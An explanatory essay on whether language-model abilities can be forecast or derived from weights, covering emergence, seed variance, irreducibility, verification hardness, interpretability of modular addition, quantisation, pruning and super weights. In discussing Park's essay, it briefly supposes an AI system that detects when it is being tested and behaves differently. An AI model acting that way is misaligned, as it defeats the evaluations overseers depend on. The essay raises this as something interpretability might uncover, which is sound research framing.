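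Some tasks also require a model to have a strict minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer (the attention-based design that language models use) cannot solve without a certain number of layers. The paper presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. It is a good one for that task, which the researcher designed, but it doesn't show how many of the abilities on Wei's list depend on such a limit.

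### Luck in training

Most graphs of ability against size show one model at each size, since training a large model many times would cost too much. To study what this practice hides, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The models trained on sums with up to 35 digits and were tested on sums with 40.

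At many model sizes, some runs handled the longer sums well, others failed, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

This would mislead someone who trains only one model per size. Suppose the chance of a successful run at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. A developer might well see two failures followed by three successes and conclude that the ability "emerges" at the third size. Another developer using different seeds could see it appear at the second or the fourth. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on a counting task, with the same data and settings, some seeds produced a sharp jump and others an almost straight line.

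The two clusters remained under a continuous measure based on the loss, so exact-match scoring alone did not create them. Models below a minimum size (three layers in one series of experiments) could not succeed, and the cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly at that size. Most runs at that size still failed, so a developer looking at one model of each size would have placed the minimum too high.

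For evidence from real language models, the researchers took models from Qwen2.5, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture. When 10 per cent of the text was MMLU, the runs of the half-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model were consistently in the higher group.

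This is weaker evidence than the experiments on addition, because the models kept most of their original weights and the groups differed largely in whether they had learned to answer a multiple-choice question in the right format. Nobody has trained a frontier model from scratch 80 times to see how much its abilities vary. If the pattern holds for frontier models too, forecasts of new abilities should be stated as probabilities, and a confident prediction about a single training run will sometimes be wrong for reasons that could not have been seen in any curve.

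### How well forecasts have done

Snell and colleagues tried to predict an ability while every available model was still at chance. Their method uses fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss, and therefore earlier, than models that only see a few examples in a prompt. The more fine-tuning examples they used, the earlier the ability appeared.

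They therefore fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples and recorded the loss at which each group began to improve. They fitted a curve to those points and extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to forecast the loss at which a model without fine-tuning would begin to improve. On four standard tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. In some cases the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the computing needed for the ability to appear.

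An error of 0.1 can be large, since by the corrected formula, lowering Chinchilla's loss by that much would take about 300 times as much computing. The same drop takes far less computing for the models in the experiment, which were smaller and at an earlier point on the curve. The researchers also chose tests on which larger models were already known to succeed, and they had suitable examples for fine-tuning. A forecaster would have neither advantage when trying to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

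Other researchers have tried to extend scaling laws from the loss to scores on tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed existing data and found that scores followed a straight line in only 39 per cent of cases after a suitable mathematical transformation. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

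More recent work suggests that the reliability of a forecast depends heavily on how closely the large model resembles the small ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that in controlled settings accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding that loss corresponds to ability across changes in scale and even in architecture, provided that the training data stay the same. A developer who improves the data for the next model therefore loses some of the basis for predicting its abilities.

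*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a different approach, training a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families it hadn't been trained on. This is probably the best general result so far. But the average error could be this low even if the network was far off on a task where accuracy changes abruptly, and those are the tasks that worry people most.

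Some researchers look inside models for signs that an ability is about to appear. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), abilities appeared abruptly and at random times during training, as the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied the learned attention patterns into an earlier version of the same model, the ability appeared sooner than it otherwise would have. Learning the pattern was therefore the bottleneck, and larger models seem to learn such patterns more efficiently.

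In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) claims to predict when an ability will appear in an individual training run by watching for internal precursors. In one artificial language, a simple precursor gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the ability was blocked from developing, while a rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave none. The approach is promising but not yet established for large models, since this single-author preprint covers small models and abilities whose mechanism is already known.

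According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers cannot yet tell whether new methods will make emergence easier to forecast, and they disagree about how unpredictable the jumps in ability are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, takes the more pessimistic view that scaling laws fitted to small models offer limited insight into larger ones. That view is too pessimistic about predicting the loss, but it seems about right for predicting a particular dangerous ability that no existing model has.

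### What follows for premise 2

A failed forecast from small models is not evidence that a large model's behaviour can't be derived from its own weights. Take the eight-parameter network from the first section. A network with only one relu unit cannot compute "exactly one of the two is 1", whatever its weights, and gets at most three of the four rows right. Adding a second unit makes all four possible. Someone who had studied only one-unit networks might have been surprised by this, and the ability is emergent by Wei's definition, but the complete table can still be calculated from the eight parameters and the formula.

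So the stronger reading of premise 2 would get no support even if Schaeffer and colleagues were wrong about every case. The weaker reading would be unaffected if they were right about every case, because nobody can learn what a single weight does from a smooth curve of scores.

The research bears more on the argument's conclusion, that people can understand a model at the level of its behaviour. The loss formula supports that view, but Zhao and colleagues' experiments show its limits for particular abilities. In those experiments, two models with the same size, data and settings could differ in whether they could add long numbers. Size and data therefore do not screen off the weights for that ability, in the sense used in the previous section.

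A forecast may be missing only a small fact, such as whether the model has learned one attention pattern. A developer can find this out by testing the finished model or by looking inside it for the pattern, without knowing what every parameter does.

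## Whether behaviour can be derived from the weights

Once training ends, the weights are fixed and anyone who has them can try to work out what the model will do. People who say that behaviour "can't be derived from the weights" may be making any of three claims:

1. Nobody can read the behaviour off a single weight. This is true, as the eight-parameter network already illustrates.
2. Nobody can compute the behaviour from all the weights together. This is false, because running the model is that computation.
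3. Nobody can derive the behaviour by a route shorter than running the model. Most of the serious disagreement is about this claim, and the answer depends on which behaviour someone wants to derive.

### One answer and every answer

A computer can work out a single answer quickly. Each token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or about 208 billion operations for Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters. A person doing one operation a second would need about 6,600 years to process one token, but a machine doing a thousand trillion a second would need about a fifth of a millisecond.

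Many questions about a model concern every answer it could give, such as whether any prompt would make it reveal a password. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer testing a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^26 by now. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^1,000 prompts would remain. Running the model on a sample of prompts can show roughly how often it fails, but can't rule out a failure on an untested prompt.

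A shortcut would therefore be most valuable for statements about all inputs, and the eight-parameter network has one. Suppose its inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and let s be x1 + x2. The counting unit always outputs s. If s is at most 1, the other unit outputs 0 and the network outputs s. If s is more than 1, the network outputs s − 2(s − 1), which equals 2 − s. The output is therefore between 0 and 1 for every input. This proof uses the weights and covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

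### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" for systems that have no such shortcut. He explains in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that the only general way to find out what an irreducible system will do is to run its rules step by step. The idea is close to Bedau's weak emergence.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, formally defined computational irreducibility. Roughly, a process is irreducible if computing its nth state requires following much the same path as computing all the states before it. They proved that the nth state of such a process cannot be calculated faster than by simulating the process. Whether a given system is irreducible has to be shown separately. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting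 that irreducibility depends on how one represents the problem, so a process with no visible shortcut in one notation may have one in another.

For a language model, n could be the number of tokens it has written. Irreducibility would then mean that nobody can find the 500th token without more or less generating the 499 before it. This is plausible when the model is writing a short story, but false when it is reliably counting up from 1, since anyone can say what its 500th number will be.

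*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reports a proof that a trained model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, can carry out any computation that a computer can when given a suitable system prompt. The proof relies on checking that the model correctly follows 2,027 rules, and it allows the text to grow without limit. It follows that no single method can determine, for every starting text, whether the process will ever stop. The same limit applies to starting patterns in Conway's Game of Life, but many of those patterns are easy to predict, as are many computer programs.

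The result also depends on unlimited text. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) argue in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* that any fixed language model is equivalent to a machine with a finite, though possibly enormous, number of internal states. For such a machine, exhaustive checking could in principle determine whether it ever stops. Neither result shows whether there is a practical shortcut for answering the questions people ask about models.

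Wolfram writes of brains and neural networks that "it matters that there's irreducible computation inside". He asserts this as part of a general picture, without deriving it from any network's weights. Elsewhere in the essay he describes what brains and neural networks do as "distinctly weaker" than general computation, partly because each has a fixed number of neurons. He also holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", features of its behaviour that allow a shortcut. If he is right, people could find rules that predict much of what they care about in a model, even if the model as a whole is irreducible.

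Park's essay *The limited upside of interpretability* uses irreducibility to argue against trying to make AI safe by studying the inside of models. The idea comes from an ecology paper, which gives three reasons why ecosystems are hard to predict: nobody can list in advance which features of a niche will matter, communities of species are complex, and they can create entirely new conditions. Park thinks the same factors "seem likely to apply" to very advanced AI systems, which would "plausibly" make them irreducible too. This is an argument from analogy, as Park's wording reflects. It also concerns a system together with its surroundings. The weights don't determine what a user will type, so the course of a conversation could be unpredictable even if the model followed a very simple rule.

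Park accepts that simplified models can make reliable predictions of limited scope. One reader replied in the comments that these predictions may be the ones that matter. AlphaZero is a chess program stronger than any person. Nobody can predict each of its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, a researcher might find that an AI system checks whether it is still in a test environment and behaves differently depending on the result. That would be important to know, and discovering it wouldn't require predicting any particular sentence. Park agreed that coarser predictions were possible but remained fairly pessimistic about deriving them from a model's internals.

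The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that there is no analytical way to infer a model's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons, or to infer what the neurons do from the abilities. He calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible".

He is right that abilities do not determine what the neurons do. The first section described two different networks that compute "exactly one of the two is 1", and nobody could tell them apart from their answers. But this doesn't affect whether the weights determine the abilities. Similarly, many arrangements of atoms have a temperature of 350 kelvin, and each arrangement still determines the temperature.

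Havlík bases the inference from neurons to abilities on the complexity of the networks, their sensitivity to small changes and an analogy with cellular automata such as Life. He introduces the analogy with the word "hypothetically" and offers no proof that it holds for a trained network. He concludes that abilities can't be derived except by "realising them" through the learning process. This concerns predicting the outcome of training rather than deriving behaviour from finished weights.

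So none of these three writers proves that a trained language model is irreducible.

### What computer scientists have proved to be hard

The main hardness proofs are about statements that cover many inputs or many possible explanations. Irreducibility is a different question, about how much computation it takes to follow a single run.

The proof above that the small network's output stays between 0 and 1 is an example of verification. It was split into cases according to whether each relu unit was on or off. In each case, the network reduces to linear formulas that a computer can check quickly. The small network needed only two cases, but each additional unit can double the number. With 300 units there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

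Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to confirm that a given input violates a property. But in the worst case, the time that known methods take to find such an input, or to prove that none exists, grows explosively with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this growth.

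The same researchers also found that the worst case doesn't have to arise in practice. Their program splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method, points out that many problems don't require these splits. The original program verified properties of the networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Those networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier tools could analyse, but still tiny compared with a language model.

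Finding explanations inside a network is also hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, the type of network that makes up the feed-forward part of a language model, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Among other things, they asked whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on its own.

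Finding the smallest circuit is NP-complete for a single input. For all inputs, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder, because even checking a proposed circuit could mean searching through every input. The problem stays hard for networks with few layers. No efficient method can guarantee even a nearly smallest circuit under any of the standard types of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered.

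Efficient programs can answer some more modest questions. They can find the neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. They can also find a circuit that reproduces the output for one input, along with one neuron whose removal breaks the circuit, though the circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search tools mostly solve this easier problem, which would explain why the circuits they find often fail on inputs outside the researchers' tests.

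These are worst-case results, which mean that no efficient method will work for every possible network, including one designed to encode a difficult puzzle, if the field's usual assumptions are correct. They don't show that a network trained on ordinary text is among the difficult ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they say the evidence so far is against it. For the single-input version, they suggest translating the problem into a standard logic problem for which good solving programs exist.

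A researcher can also get around the search by guessing how a network works and then testing the guess.

### A network that adds on a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). The network has one layer and, going by its published dimensions, a little over 225,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

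They found that the network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a hand on a dial. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a hand that passes the top of the dial starts again from zero, as modular addition requires. The calculation has three steps:

1. The table of numbers that the network looks up for each input a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k sets how many times the hand goes round as a runs from 0 to 113. The network mainly uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
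2. The attention and feed-forward components combine the two inputs with the school identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This gives the position of the hand for the sum.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) and add up the results for the five values of k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

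The network needs several dials because a single dial can score a wrong answer almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 50, the dial with k = 14 scores the right answer, 37, at 1 and the wrong answer, 45, at 0.998. If all five dials count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. The weights connecting the 512 neurons of the feed-forward part to the output reduce almost entirely to ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five dials. When the researchers removed everything except these patterns from the network's final scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. When they removed any one of the five dials, the loss rose sharply.

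This is an effective theory of the network, with five dials in place of more than 225,000 weights. It explains how the network can add pairs that it never saw in training. Researchers used a detailed description of the network's neurons to deduce what it had generalised, which counts against Havlík's claim, made about similar cases, that there is no satisfactory way to do this, even in principle.

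However, much of their evidence came from running the network on all 12,769 pairs and looking for regular waves in its activations, rather than from the weights alone. The work also took a lot of manual effort. The five dials account for only 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores.

### The jump in test accuracy

The same network showed "grokking", in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its test accuracy then rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

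Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could see what was happening before the jump. They measured how well the network did with only the five dials, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. Both measures changed gradually while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it built the dials while still relying partly on memory. Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks weights, then removed the memorised answers. Performance on new pairs improved suddenly at this stage, although the network had already learned the algorithm.

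These measures are of limited use for forecasting. The researchers defined them using the five values of k from the finished network, so the measures could not have been calculated in advance. The researchers also say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

### Other networks and other representations

The explanation doesn't necessarily apply to every network that performs the same task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for modular addition. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network that added numbers presented as pictures.

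For some time, there seemed to be no comparably simple explanation of how trained networks do modular multiplication. Researchers who looked for waves in these networks found every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they were looking for the wrong kind of wave.

If the modulus is a prime number, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3^2 and 6 is 3^3, so 2 × 6 is 3^5, which is 5. When the paper's analysis orders the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network is again adding on a dial. It had seemed to offer no shortcut only because of how people represented the problem, so failing to find a simple description is weak evidence that none exists.

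### Proofs that are shorter than testing

Nanda and colleagues' explanation is well supported, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of this kind into proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has 8,320 parameters, calculated from the published dimensions.

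The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, and copy the numbers they attend to into the output, so they usually output the largest number.

There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so a computer can try them all. Gross and colleagues compared this exhaustive check with proofs that use the explanation to cover many sequences at once. The figures are averages over the 151 networks.

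| Method | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse attention and copying separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to group cases | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof that guarantees 95.3 per cent takes about one four-millionth of the work of trying every sequence. For these networks, then, a statement about all inputs can be derived from the weights without trying each input. Across 102 types of proof, the shorter ones seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and the guarantees were tighter when that understanding matched the network more closely.

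The guarantee falls because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model has 61 layers, and the unexplained part of each layer can shift the output by one unit in either direction. If the shifts are independent, they will typically add up to about 8 units, but a proof that doesn't establish how they combine must allow for all 61. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors", and even in their one-layer networks some of the short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

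Nobody appears to have explained any ability of a large language model as completely as researchers have explained the modular-addition network, or to have proved a comparable guarantee for a large language model. The largest publicly downloadable models have over 100 million times as many parameters as the networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Their tasks are also harder to specify. A proof of accuracy requires an exact definition of the right answer, and no such definition exists for a good summary or harmless advice.

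## How much any single parameter matters

An explanation of a model can be shorter than the model's file only if it leaves out most of the parameters. Changing some parameters and comparing the model's behaviour before and after can show which ones the explanation can leave out. If the behaviour stays the same, explaining it doesn't require those parameters' exact original values. Engineers routinely run this test when they shrink model files to make them cheaper to use.

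### Rounding the weights

Models usually hold each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 values. Quantisation rounds the weights so that they fit in fewer bits. With 4 bits, only 16 values are available. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the software can use those 16 values to store each weight as the nearest multiple of 0.1, so 0.2371 becomes 0.2. With 3 bits, the same range has only eight values, about 0.21 apart.

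In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compared several rounding methods on open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for two of the models, with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each range runs from the worst rounding method to the best.

| Model and tests | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
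| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 74.8 | 74.1 to 77.3 | 64.4 to 74.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, general | 73.0 | 71.7 to 73.3 | 68.7 to 71.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 72.5 | 61.2 to 73.2 | 45.7 to 67.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 63.7 | 60.7 to 65.3 | 60.3 to 62.7 |

Most of the tests had only 100 questions, so gaps of a point or two mean little. At 4 bits, the larger model lost at most 0.7 points on reasoning, so about three-quarters of the bits in its weights hardly affected how often it was right.

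The smaller model's results depended much more on the method. Rounding each weight to the nearest value cut its reasoning average to 61.2. AWQ, a method that accounts for the activations the weights multiply, left the average at 73.2 with the same number of bits. Small errors in the weights are therefore harmless only if they have little effect on what the layers compute.

Accuracy scores also don't capture some changes in behaviour. At 4 bits, Qwen3-30B wrote between 4 and 43 per cent more reasoning on average, depending on the method. At 3 bits, one version of Qwen3-4B wrote nearly four times as much. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) describes a compressed version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that used words such as "Wait" and "But" about twice as often as the original, and solved 20 of 40 maths problems instead of 27. The paper labels this version "2-bit", but it takes up 7.23 bits per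 weight, so it isn't evidence about true 2-bit storage.

### Setting weights to zero

Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. *QK-Wanda* (2026) reports the effect of zeroing half of the query and key weights in a 70-billion-parameter model. These weights determine how much information attention takes from each earlier token, and they make up only a small part of the model. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) covers removing whole blocks of weights from across the model.

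Other researchers measure the damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, so lower is better. *S³* (2026) uses this measure for models that lose two of every four weights without retraining. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) uses it to compare six ways of choosing which quarter of a model to remove.

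| Model | Weights removed | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | Half of query and key weights | Accuracy | 71.50% | 71.37% | *QK-Wanda* |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | Accuracy | 72.12% | 71.09% | *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | Accuracy | 72.12% | 66.48% | *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* |
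| Qwen3-4B | 20% | Accuracy | 65.38% | 62.99% | *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* |
| Qwen3-4B | Two of every four | Perplexity | 16.44 | 27.93 at best | *S³* |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Two of every four | Perplexity | 26.13 | 126.23 at best | *S³* |
| Qwen3-8B | 25%, best method | Perplexity | 9.73 | 13.54 | *Prune, Update and Trim* |
| Qwen3-8B | 25%, worst method | Perplexity | 9.73 | 5,072 | *Prune, Update and Trim* |

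Removing weights does more harm than rounding them. Larger models lose less performance in both kinds of test. If that trend continues, individual values should matter even less in models with trillions of parameters, but none of these tests includes a model that large.

The last two rows show that the number of weights removed is a poor guide to the damage. Removing the same share of Qwen3-8B made it either somewhat worse at predicting text or useless, depending on which weights were removed.

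### Removing whole layers

An AI Frontiers commentary against mechanistic interpretability argues that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. It concludes that studying individual components in isolation offers far fewer insights than studying how they are organised.

A language model can lose many of its parameters and still keep most of its performance on multiple-choice tests. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then retrained the smaller models on answers written by the originals. The smaller version of Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly 90 per cent of the original's performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63.4 per cent on tests where it had to write the answer itself.

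Pruning reduced performance most in mathematics. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 79.3 to 0.9 per cent, and retraining on problems from the same collection raised it only to 51.5 per cent. In one example, a pruned model set up a problem about chickens correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, found a similar contrast in Qwen3-8B. Its MMLU score declined gradually as they removed layers, but removing just two or three made it far worse at competition mathematics, and giving it more tokens to reason with no longer helped much. The paper is inconsistent about whether removing a single layer is enough to cause this. Further training on up to 10,000 worked examples did not repair the damage.

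Long answers are fragile partly because a small chance of error at each step compounds, as in the earlier example of ten-token answers. But compounding can't be the whole explanation, since Shrestha and colleagues also found lower accuracy on sums with single-digit answers.

*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why multiple-choice scores hold up when some layers are removed. The researchers found that the correct choice emerges abruptly partway through the layers. Removing layers after that point has little effect, while removing earlier ones makes performance collapse immediately.

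These results weaken the conclusion in AI Frontiers. Shrestha and colleagues removed layers one at a time. Removing some layers made almost no difference, while removing others sharply reduced scores on mathematics and code, though the models' ability to summarise articles was mostly unaffected. If removing one layer ruins a model's arithmetic, studying that layer should reveal something about how the model does arithmetic.

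### Super weights

In some models, a single weight is indispensable. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues found one such weight in Llama-7B, an older model with about 7 billion parameters. When they set it to zero, the model wrote gibberish.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Zero the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211 |
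| Zero 7,000 other very large weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Zero the super weight, but restore the activation it creates | 50.09% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight. Changes to single weights, like single-letter changes in DNA, vary enormously in their effects, and a weight's size does not indicate whether it matters.

Yu and colleagues have a partial explanation. The super weight is in the feed-forward network of an early layer, where it multiplies an activation that is already unusually large. The product is much larger than the other terms in the sum, so the result is an enormous activation. Each layer adds its results to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them, so this activation persists through the rest of the model, whatever the prompt.

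One effect of the super weight is to lower the probability of very common words. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0 per cent. With the weight still removed, restoring the enormous activation it normally produces recovered only about two-fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in some other way.

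In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on five models, using the positions that Yu's team had published. Perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B, setting two weights to zero raised it from 9.59 to 42,024. The model's accuracy on an easy multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, which again suggests that such tests understate the damage.

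They saw no effect in five other models and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose which weights to test by size alone, which Yu's results had already shown to be unreliable. Those models may have super weights that nobody has looked for with a reliable method.

The evidence on mixture-of-experts models is thin. In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports that three such models kept writing coherently after losing their candidate super weights, while a fourth, Qwen3-MoE, broke down when it lost three. Those three weights are in experts that other researchers had already identified as critical. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that open models of this type commonly contain such experts, but extremely few of them. Wesel suggests that training methods that spread work evenly across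 experts stop any one weight from becoming indispensable, but has not tested the idea.

### Different files, same function

The super weight is at position (3968, 7003) in its weight matrix in Llama-7B and at (2070, 7310) in Mistral-7B. There is no reason to expect the positions to match, because the hidden units in a layer have no natural order.

The network with two hidden units from the first section shows why. Its file contains 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2. Swapping the two units changes the file to 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 0, −2, 1. Half the entries are different, but the network gives the same output for every input because it adds the same two results in the opposite order.

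Rescaling a unit's parameters also leaves the function unchanged. Multiplying the second unit's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 changes the file to 1, 1, 10, 10, 0, −10, 1, −0.2. The unit's output is ten times larger, since relu(10z) = 10 relu(z), and the smaller output weight cancels the increase. Any positive number would work in place of 10.

A layer with n hidden units has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). For n = 4,096, that is about 10^13,000. A model with 60 such layers would have about 10^780,000 equivalent files, without counting rescaling. Many current models use a different function instead of relu, but their units can still swap places.

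A statement such as "the fifth parameter is 0" explains nothing on its own, because it can become false when units swap places. A good explanation must stay true when units swap places or change scale, as in "one unit counts the inputs and the other cancels the count when both inputs are on".

The weights still matter. Swapping and rescaling preserve the function only because they change several weights together. Changing only the −0.2 in the rescaled file would change the rule.

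### Changing one bit before training

Separately trained networks usually differ in more than the order and scale of their units. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network to sort small pictures into ten classes, then trained it again after changing only one bit of one starting weight. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

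After three passes through the training data, the original network's accuracy was 30.85 per cent and the altered one's was 41.27. After 500 passes, they had reached 90.0 and 90.12 per cent. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times and compared the results with 100 runs in which they varied every source of randomness, including all the starting weights.

| Comparison between runs | One bit of one weight differs | All random sources differ |
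|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 0.21 points | 0.26 points |
| Test pictures on which two runs disagree | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from averaging two runs | 1.82 points | 1.82 points |

So changing one bit had almost as much effect as starting afresh. A small language model gave similar results. Pairs of runs disagreed on 17.7 per cent of predictions after a one-bit change and on 17.4 per cent when everything varied.

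Summers and Dinneen changed the weight before training, and hundreds of passes through the data then amplified the difference. Havlík cites this work to support the claim that any seemingly negligible change in a neuron's weight can significantly affect the behaviour of the entire network, but Summers and Dinneen did not alter a trained network.

Quantisation does alter finished networks. Rounding 0.2371 to 0.2 changes a weight by 16 per cent, whereas the one-bit change above was less than one part in 10 million. A large model can still work well after nearly all its weights are rounded, so its accuracy isn't sensitive to tiny changes in a typical one. Havlík's claim is more plausible for the exact wording of long answers. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the text follows from that choice.

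Accuracy barely varied from run to run. Knowing the network's design, data and training settings was enough to predict its accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point, but not the network's answer for every picture. Accuracy is not always this stable, as the earlier experiments on adding long numbers showed.

### Whether separate models learn the same features

The picture experiment gives mixed evidence on how much separately trained networks have in common. Averaging two identical networks would produce no gain, so the 1.82-point gain means that the networks had learned partly different things.

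However, the runs made many of the same mistakes. Each run was wrong on about 10 per cent of the pictures. If the mistakes were independent, two runs would both be wrong on about 1 per cent. But they disagreed on only 10.6 per cent, so both must have been wrong on at least 4.7 per cent, almost half of each run's mistakes. The networks may share features that mislead them, or some pictures may be hard for any network.

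In the work on modular addition, where researchers know the mechanism, separately trained networks sometimes learned the same method and sometimes learned different ones. Super weights have a similar role in several families of language model. This suggests that some mechanisms recur, but not that a complete explanation of one large model would apply to another.

### Which parameters we can ignore

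To explain a large model's accuracy on common tests, we can ignore the exact value and file position of nearly every weight. However, removing half of the weights usually does clear harm, even though removing almost any one of them would not. A weight may be dispensable only while others can compensate for its removal.

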